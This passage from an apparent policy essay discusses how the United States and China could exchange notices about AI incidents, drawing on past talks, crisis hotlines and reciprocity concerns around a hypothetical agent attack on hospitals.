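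Past talks give reason for caution about a detailed agreement on inquiries and shared tests. At the previous official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a former American diplomat recalls that past talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances". A detailed agreement would give the two sides much more to argue about.

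Part of the Brookings argument became outdated in September, when the presidents agreed to set up a channel. Exchanging practices would help the channel's staff, since officials who use the same words for the same kinds of failure can understand a short notice. On the night of the attack, though, it would help only if they also knew whom to call. Xiao proposes a practical middle course in which the relevant agencies first name emergency contacts and later build more formal procedures around them. This would require little more than keeping a few people on duty, and the two governments could do it before settling any of the legal wording.

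NIPP (2026), an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed international rules on AI, while the United States would comply. The argument concerns limits on developing AI, where the side that cheats could gain a lead. It applies less to incident notices, because a government that explains its own accident also protects itself from being mistaken for an attacker. But one-sided reporting would still do harm, because American officials would soon stop searching for answers to China's questions if China answered none of theirs.

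Chinese experts have the opposite worry. Cai insists on reciprocity, including in incident reports, and says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. A duty to answer might burden the Americans more, because developers of closed American models hold detailed records of customer use, while a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights has no records of what other people do with them. China could truthfully reply that it had no records to search, but the United States might suspect that it had not tried to find any.

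In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao suggests starting with less sensitive, non-military subjects because verification and trust are so difficult in military ones. An attack on a hospital by an unknown gang would be a reasonable place to start, unlike the same agent in a military network, even though a mistake there could do far more damage.

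Even a well-designed notice is useless if the other state doesn't answer. Elmgren and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing of 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the defence line during the 2023 dispute over its balloon. But Ruhl notes that the defence line was reportedly used in 2020, when Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured his worried Chinese counterpart that no American attack was coming.

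Ruhl thinks that China's habit of ignoring hotlines is a reason to practise using them. Practice may help when a duty officer does not know what to do, but it will help less when leaders have chosen silence to show their anger, as they seem to have done in several of these cases. A written notice has an advantage over a telephone call here because a technical official can read it and block the server addresses without needing permission to reply. A warning about an agent in China's hospitals could therefore protect them even if Beijing never answered it.
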